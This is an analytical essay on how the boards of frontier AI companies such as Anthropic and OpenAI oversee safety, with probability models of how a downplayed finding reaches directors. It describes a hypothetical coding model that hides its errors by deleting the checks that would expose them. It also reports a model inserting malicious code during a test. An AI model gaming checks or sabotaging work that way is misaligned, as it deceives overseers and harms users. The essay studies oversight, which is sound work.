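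A single share gives the co-founders 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors. If most of the founders can't agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The founders' share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date.

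It is harder to establish how the trust could lose its power. These are the main accounts, in order:

| Date | Account | How others could change or override the trust |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Morley and colleagues | A supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, and the required share would grow over time |
| June 2026 | Fried, in Gioino | A supermajority of investors could end the trust and remove its directors |
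| Early October 2026 | loops | The charter contained no such override, so any override had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public |
| Late October 2026 | Mowshowitz | The founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust |

Before the filing, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and staff are now the people to watch. An alliance of managers and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and Anthropic may have given a similar alliance a formal way to win. But the founders would need the employees' support, and employees who thought management was hiding something could withhold it.

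An earlier version of *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* also required 75% of the board to approve any change to the trust's powers. On a full board of seven, that meant six votes, so any two directors could have blocked a change. Anthropic should keep a rule like this because it would let directors appointed by the trust protect the trust's powers.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, neither an AI safety specialist. The article reports that Reed Hastings is the lead independent director, so the outside directors have someone other than Daniela Amodei to organise them. However, Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors. Stock exchange rules would normally forbid this, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board.

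### Founders who control everything

Founders have more power at three of Anthropic's large competitors. Mark Zuckerberg has around 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold just over half the votes at Alphabet. Elon Musk held about 79% of the votes at SpaceX before it merged with xAI. These founders can replace the entire board, so directors who find a problem can try to persuade them, resign or go public, but can't keep outvoting them. Anthropic's founders cannot replace most of their board, as long as the trust fills its seats and the founders do not overrule the trust.

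### Has a board ever stopped a release?

The best evidence is Kolter's testimony about the SSC's two formal requests for a delay. He was describing his own committee, but he was under oath. No public record appears to show that the SSC has permanently blocked a model against management's wishes. It is not publicly known whether the committee played any part in OpenAI's decision to cancel an Astra launch in October 2026.

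There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trust or its outside directors stopping, delaying or changing a release. They may have done so privately, or management may have held models back before anyone needed to ask. The same is true of the boards of Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's later testimony that models were delayed more than once is some evidence against this. Delaying a model is a modest use of power, but employees did not respond by threatening to move to Microsoft, as they did after the board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

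### Is detection useless without power?

Research on fraud suggests that authority need not be a board's first concern, because finding a problem can be useful even if the board can't fix it. Employees, journalists and short sellers exposed many frauds without having any authority over the companies involved. They found evidence and told people who could act on it.

Directors are less free than journalists to disclose what they learn, because they owe the company confidentiality, so they need someone they can legitimately tell. At Anthropic, that could be the trustees, who contributed a closing commentary to the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) and could use future commentaries to disclose a disagreement. At OpenAI, it could be the attorneys general.

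A lack of power can still do harm earlier, by discouraging directors from looking. Suppose that a thorough search of the test records would cost a director 2 units of trouble and has a 10% chance of turning up a serious problem. Fixing such a problem is worth 50 units to her. If *a* is the chance that the board can get it fixed, the search is worth her time when

0.1 × *a* × 50 > 2

which means that *a* must be above 40%. A director at a company whose founder usually gets his way might put *a* at 10%, and she would not bother. Now suppose that she could take the problem to a regulator who would get it fixed in half the cases where the board fails. The overall chance of a fix rises to 55% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), and the search becomes worthwhile even though the board is no stronger.

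There seems to be no direct test of whether boards with little authority investigate less. Theranos supports the idea only weakly, because its directors had checked very little even before Elizabeth Holmes acquired nearly all the votes.

Adams and Ferreira argue that managers tell a board less when it is more likely to intervene. If they are right, a board that gains the power to stop a model should get its own sources of information at the same time.

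### Whether regulation has to do this work

In a May 2024 article for *The Economist*, Toner and McCauley concluded that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments need to regulate AI companies. Their pessimism is worth taking seriously because they had held about as much legal power over a company as directors can have. However, they may also have had an interest in blaming the governance structure for a fight they handled badly.

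Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that they did not accept this account of events at OpenAI. They pointed to the WilmerHale review and said they had found Altman forthcoming in months of almost daily contact. Their reply addresses the criticism of Altman better than it addresses the argument about profit. Even if Altman has been candid, that does not show whether the structure would work with a chief executive who was not, which is the situation it exists for.

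Fried offers a different defence, that guardians work best when investors can remove them. If investors strongly dislike a plan, he expects Anthropic's trustees to back off, and he thinks this restraint makes the arrangement workable. It may well help the trust survive, but investors would also want the trustees to drop a safety problem that is expensive to fix.

Morley and colleagues, who helped design the trust, defend it more cautiously, as "a kind of modest experiment". Anthropic has the most elaborate governance of the frontier AI companies, but its public benefit report lists AI safety "backstopped by law" among its goals, so the company does not treat its governance as a substitute for regulation.

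A regulator's main advantage is that it can bind every developer at once. In 2023 OpenAI's staff could threaten to continue their work at Microsoft, where OpenAI's directors had no authority. A government order to halt work across the industry would have applied to Microsoft too. Regulation also reduces the competitive disadvantage of caution, since a board that delays a model on its own may lose customers to a rival.

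Regulators also have to find the problem, and they are further from the evidence than directors are. A board can ask for a test's results the day it finishes, while an agency may not know that the model exists. Laws also take years to pass, and companies are making decisions about dangerous models now. Toner and McCauley are right that boards can't oversee these companies alone, but a regulator would still want directors who notice problems.

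OpenAI's agreement with California already combines the two to some extent. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior executives every quarter. The agreement does not require the same of the SSC, whose members are likely to know most about a dangerous model. California could ask Kolter to attend as well, and to spend part of each meeting with the state's lawyers without OpenAI's executives present.

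## One downplayed safety problem traced through four boards

Kolter could only tell the state's lawyers about problems he had heard of. Several things have to go right before a director hears of a problem that management has played down, and one of them can easily go wrong, as a hypothetical example shows.

A developer is about to release a model that writes software. In 18 of 600 test tasks, or 3%, the model made an error and hid it from the people overseeing its work, for example by deleting the check that would have exposed it. Engineers retrained the model and repeated the same tasks, and it hid only 2 errors. Management's summary for the board calls the behaviour "rare and resolved". But after the retraining, a researcher also tested the model on 500 new tasks, and it hid errors in 15 of them, again 3%. The retraining seems to have reduced the behaviour on the original tasks but hardly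 at all on new ones. The researcher's manager considers the result preliminary and leaves it out of the summary.

### Four boards

To detect the problem, a board has to receive the researcher's result, and a director has to read it. Someone then has to understand that the fix failed and press management until they admit it. The chance of detection is the product of the chances of these four steps. Each figure below assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

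| Board | Evidence arrives | A director reads it | Someone understands it | Someone presses management | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eminent generalists who rely on management | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 3% |
| The same board with a safety expert | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 9% |
| Generalists with a separate reporting line | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 12% |
| Both an expert and a reporting line | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 31% |

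These numbers are invented to show how the steps combine, and nobody has measured them for a real board. The research in earlier sections gives some reason to think that experts and reporting lines help, but it doesn't show how much.

The generalists usually read "rare and resolved" and move on to the next item. If the researcher's result does reach them, a former finance chief may think 3% sounds small. An expert would recognise at once that the new tasks matter more than the old ones, but four times out of five the result never reaches her. A board with a separate reporting line but no expert usually gets the result, but seven times in ten nobody sees why it is important.

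The board with both still misses the problem more than two-thirds of the time, although each of its four steps works at least 70% of the time. Even if the evidence always arrived and someone always understood it, the board would detect the problem only 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), because directors would sometimes fail to read the evidence or press management about it.

### When the expert matters more than the channel

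In the example, the expert multiplies the chance of detection by 2.7 (0.8 ÷ 0.3), and the reporting line multiplies it by 3.5 (0.7 ÷ 0.2). A board that can make only one improvement should choose the one with the larger ratio. Which one that is depends on where the board starts. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Generalists | With expert | With reporting line | With both |
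|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 9% | 12% | 31% |
| Management is more candid (evidence arrives 0.5 of the time without a separate line) | 8% | 22% | 12% | 31% |
| The finding is subtle (generalists understand it 0.1 of the time) | 1% | 9% | 4% | 31% |
| The finding is obvious (generalists understand it 0.7 of the time) | 8% | 9% | 27% | 31% |
| Staff are afraid (the reporting line raises arrival only to 0.3) | 3% | 9% | 5% | 13% |
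| Directors are very busy (they read it 0.4 of the time) | 2% | 4% | 6% | 16% |

The expert is better when management passes such findings to the board more than about 26% of the time, since 0.7 ÷ 0.26 is about 2.7. She is also better for subtle findings and at companies where staff are too frightened to use the reporting line. The reporting line is better when anyone could understand the problem but management withholds it from the board, as at Wells Fargo.

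The calculation probably understates the expert's value because it assumes she only waits for evidence. She might notice that the summary doesn't cover new tasks and ask about them. If her questions raised the chance of the evidence reaching the board from 0.2 to 0.4, her board would detect the problem 18% of the time, a higher rate than with the reporting line. But management may become more guarded once it has to satisfy an expert.

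### A second route

Suppose the board with both improvements has a 31% chance of detecting the problem, and a second, independent route has the same chance. Both fail 47% of the time (0.686 × 0.686), so at least one detects it 53% of the time. But the routes are fully independent only if different people read and act on what arrives through each. At Anthropic, for instance, one route could lead to the directors and the other to the trustees.

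If the second route brings the same evidence to the same directors, it raises only the chance that the evidence reaches them, from 70% to 91%. Directors who didn't understand the researcher's result the first time are unlikely to understand a second copy, so the chance of detection rises only to 41%.

A shared gatekeeper is worse. Suppose both routes depend on a head of safety who lets a troubling result out of her department 40% of the time. For each route to still succeed 31% of the time overall, it must succeed 78% of the time once the result is out. Together, the two routes succeed only 38% of the time (0.4 × (1 − 0.22²)), and even ten such routes could not exceed 40%. A company could have an internal safety group, a risk officer and an ethics hotline and still have, in effect, one route to the board if all three depend on the same person.

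OpenAI's rules create some of this dependence. The 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership appoint the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and make decisions without the group. The 2023 version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, was better in one respect, because it required the group's chair to share each case with the board when sending it to the company's leaders. OpenAI could easily restore that rule. Transluce's reports to the safety committee are a more independent route.

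Outsiders can also mistake reports to a management committee for reports to the board of directors. Stelling and colleagues gave G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, half marks for its system of reporting risks to senior management and the board. G42 promises to share test results at least every six months with its "Frontier AI Governance Board", but that body consists of the general counsel and three managers responsible for AI and technology risk.

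Scrutiny was more independent in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project during a cybersecurity test. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) was running the test, so Anthropic's managers could not have hidden the incident from AISI. AISI and Anthropic then each analysed why the model had done it. A board that received both analyses could look for anything that appeared in only one.

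### False alarms

More routes also bring more false alarms. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any of several people can approve it. Hierarchies reject more good projects, and polyarchies accept more bad ones. Similarly, if four managers in a row must each pass on a warning, many true warnings get lost along with the false ones. If anyone can take a warning to the board, more of both get through.

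Suppose a developer makes 100 releases, 10 of which have a serious hidden problem, and each route to the board raises a false alarm for 5% of the sound releases.

| | Problems found (of 10) | False alarms (90 sound releases) |
|---|---|---|
| One route | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| Two independent routes | 5.3 | 8.8 |

The second route finds about two more problems and raises about four more false alarms. It is worthwhile if finding a problem does more than twice as much good as a false alarm does harm. If only 1 release in 100 had a serious problem, the good would have to be about 22 times the harm. The second route still seems worthwhile then if the problem is a model that hides its errors from its overseers, but it may not be for a minor flaw.

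The harm from a false alarm depends on how the board responds. Asking the researcher for her data might take a day, and repeating the test on more new tasks might take a week. Stopping work is far more expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). The company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI was responding to a real problem, but a board that demanded such measures by mistake would waste a great deal of money. A board should therefore ask questions after any single warning, but require better evidence before it orders a long delay.

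False alarms also wear directors out. If a string of them lowered the chance that directors read a warning from 0.8 to 0.5, and the chance that they pressed management from 0.7 to 0.4, the best board's overall chance of success would fall from 31% to 11%. Even with an expert and a reporting line, it would do no better than a board of generalists with only the reporting line.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that a company could in theory eliminate both kinds of error by suitably arranging enough fallible people, as long as they judge better than chance, and that only the cost prevents it. A similar theorem in engineering needs an infinite number of components, which, as Sah (1991) puts it in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, "to an economist, implies an infinite cost". Two or three independent routes seem sensible for a board of part-time directors.

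### Comparing what staff and directors knew

After an incident, investigators can test a board by comparing what employees knew with what directors had heard, and by measuring how long directors waited for accurate information. A California State Assembly background paper describes part of the task at Wells Fargo as finding out when, how and from whom directors learned of the wrongdoing. Directors there were told of 230 departures when there had been 2,522, and they didn't receive accurate totals until a year later. Wells Fargo counted about 80 board meetings and 31 risk committee meetings over the years its investigators examined, so management had plenty of chances to tell the directors.

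At an AI company, investigators would want to know when an employee, an executive and an outside director each first learned of the problem, and the exact words each of them read or heard. Outsiders can rarely get this information now. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that Californian officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules don't require an independent outside investigation.

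Newer federal arrangements may help. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that a White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned a defence official to design the reporting process. If that process required developers to report when an employee first noticed the behaviour and when the board heard of it, the government would soon have the data to compare companies.

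A board can make a rougher comparison before any incident occurs. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Directors could ask researchers and managers separately how often they expect the new model to hide an error in its first month of use. If their answers differ by a factor of ten, somebody should explain why before the release.

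### Drills

A board can also send a known finding up the chain and see what happens to it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2020), which helps prosecutors judge whether a company took compliance seriously, includes a similar idea. One of its questions, as paraphrased by the hotline software company NAVEX, is whether a company periodically tests its hotline, for example by tracking a report. Airports go further, using software that adds pictures of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags to check that screeners notice them. American nuclear plants must hold a full emergency exercise at least every two years, with federal inspectors watching.

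For an AI company, a drill might work like this:

1. An internal auditor picks a failed test from an older model, so that the right interpretation is already known.
2. With a researcher's help, the auditor adds it to the new model's results. Only the two of them and the chair of the safety committee know.
3. The auditor keeps every draft of the summary, to see who changed the finding and how.
4. The chair reveals the drill before anyone makes a decision about the release.

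Even four drills would be informative. If each finding has a 0.2 chance of reaching the board, the chance that none of the four arrives is 41%. If each has a 0.7 chance, that falls below 1%, so a board that received none of the four should stop believing that it has a good reporting line. The auditor can also test the directors by putting a finding on page 140 of their papers and seeing whether anyone asks about it.

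Drills have drawbacks. People who suspect a drill behave better than usual, and managers may resent being tricked. The company should tell everyone that it runs drills, but not when, and should use the results to fix the process instead of punishing whoever softened the wording.

OpenAI's 2023 framework called for a related exercise, safety drills at least once a year to build "muscle memory" for emergencies. The 2025 version lists "deprioritize safety drills" among its changes, with OpenAI saying it would continuously test its safeguards instead. Such testing is valuable, but it doesn't show whether bad news reaches directors. The safety incident plan described in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes "notifying appropriate internal teams" but doesn't mention the board at that step. A drill would quickly show whether anyone tells the safety committee.

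If the company has internal auditors, they are the natural people to run drills. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) warns that without regular independent checks, risk management can become "purely performative". *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses how much technical access auditors need and how often they should audit without causing too much friction. One drill before each major release would be a reasonable start.

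### Publishing the committee's record

Outsiders can't run drills, but they could judge a board better if it published directors' attendance, how many hours its safety committee met and what evidence the committee requested. Australia's corporate regulator, ASIC, has shown that such figures can be collected. For its *Director and officer oversight of non‑financial risk report* (2019), ASIC obtained more than 29,000 documents from seven large financial companies and interviewed 60 directors and executives.

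The companies' risk committees met between 4 and 12 times a year, totalling about 10 to 37 hours. ASIC searched the minutes for signs of active oversight, such as directors asking questions, requesting more analysis or rejecting a proposal. It found such signs for only 29% of the items that needed a decision. The minutes were brief, so directors may have challenged management more often than this suggests. But ASIC also found that managers had operated outside their boards' limits on non-financial risks for months or years at a time, and that important information was often buried in huge packs of board papers.

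One committee's charter said that its members had no duty to look for breaches of company policy. The company said it only wanted to separate the board's job from management's. An AI company's safety committee charter should give members that duty, since directors have to look for a downplayed problem to find it.

A committee can easily inflate its published figures by sitting through 40 hours of presentations or asking for 50 documents it has no intention of reading. The most useful figures would be how often the committee asked for original test records, how long management took to supply them, how many requests management refused, and how often the answer led someone to correct a summary. None of these would reveal a trade secret. The company's internal auditor should report them, so that managers aren't reporting on their own candour.

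OpenAI has also proposed a document that could make such requests more precise. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually resemble the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power, which set out an argument that a system is safe and the evidence for each step. In the example, management would have to support its claim that the problem was "resolved", and a director could ask whether the evidence included tasks the model had not seen in training.
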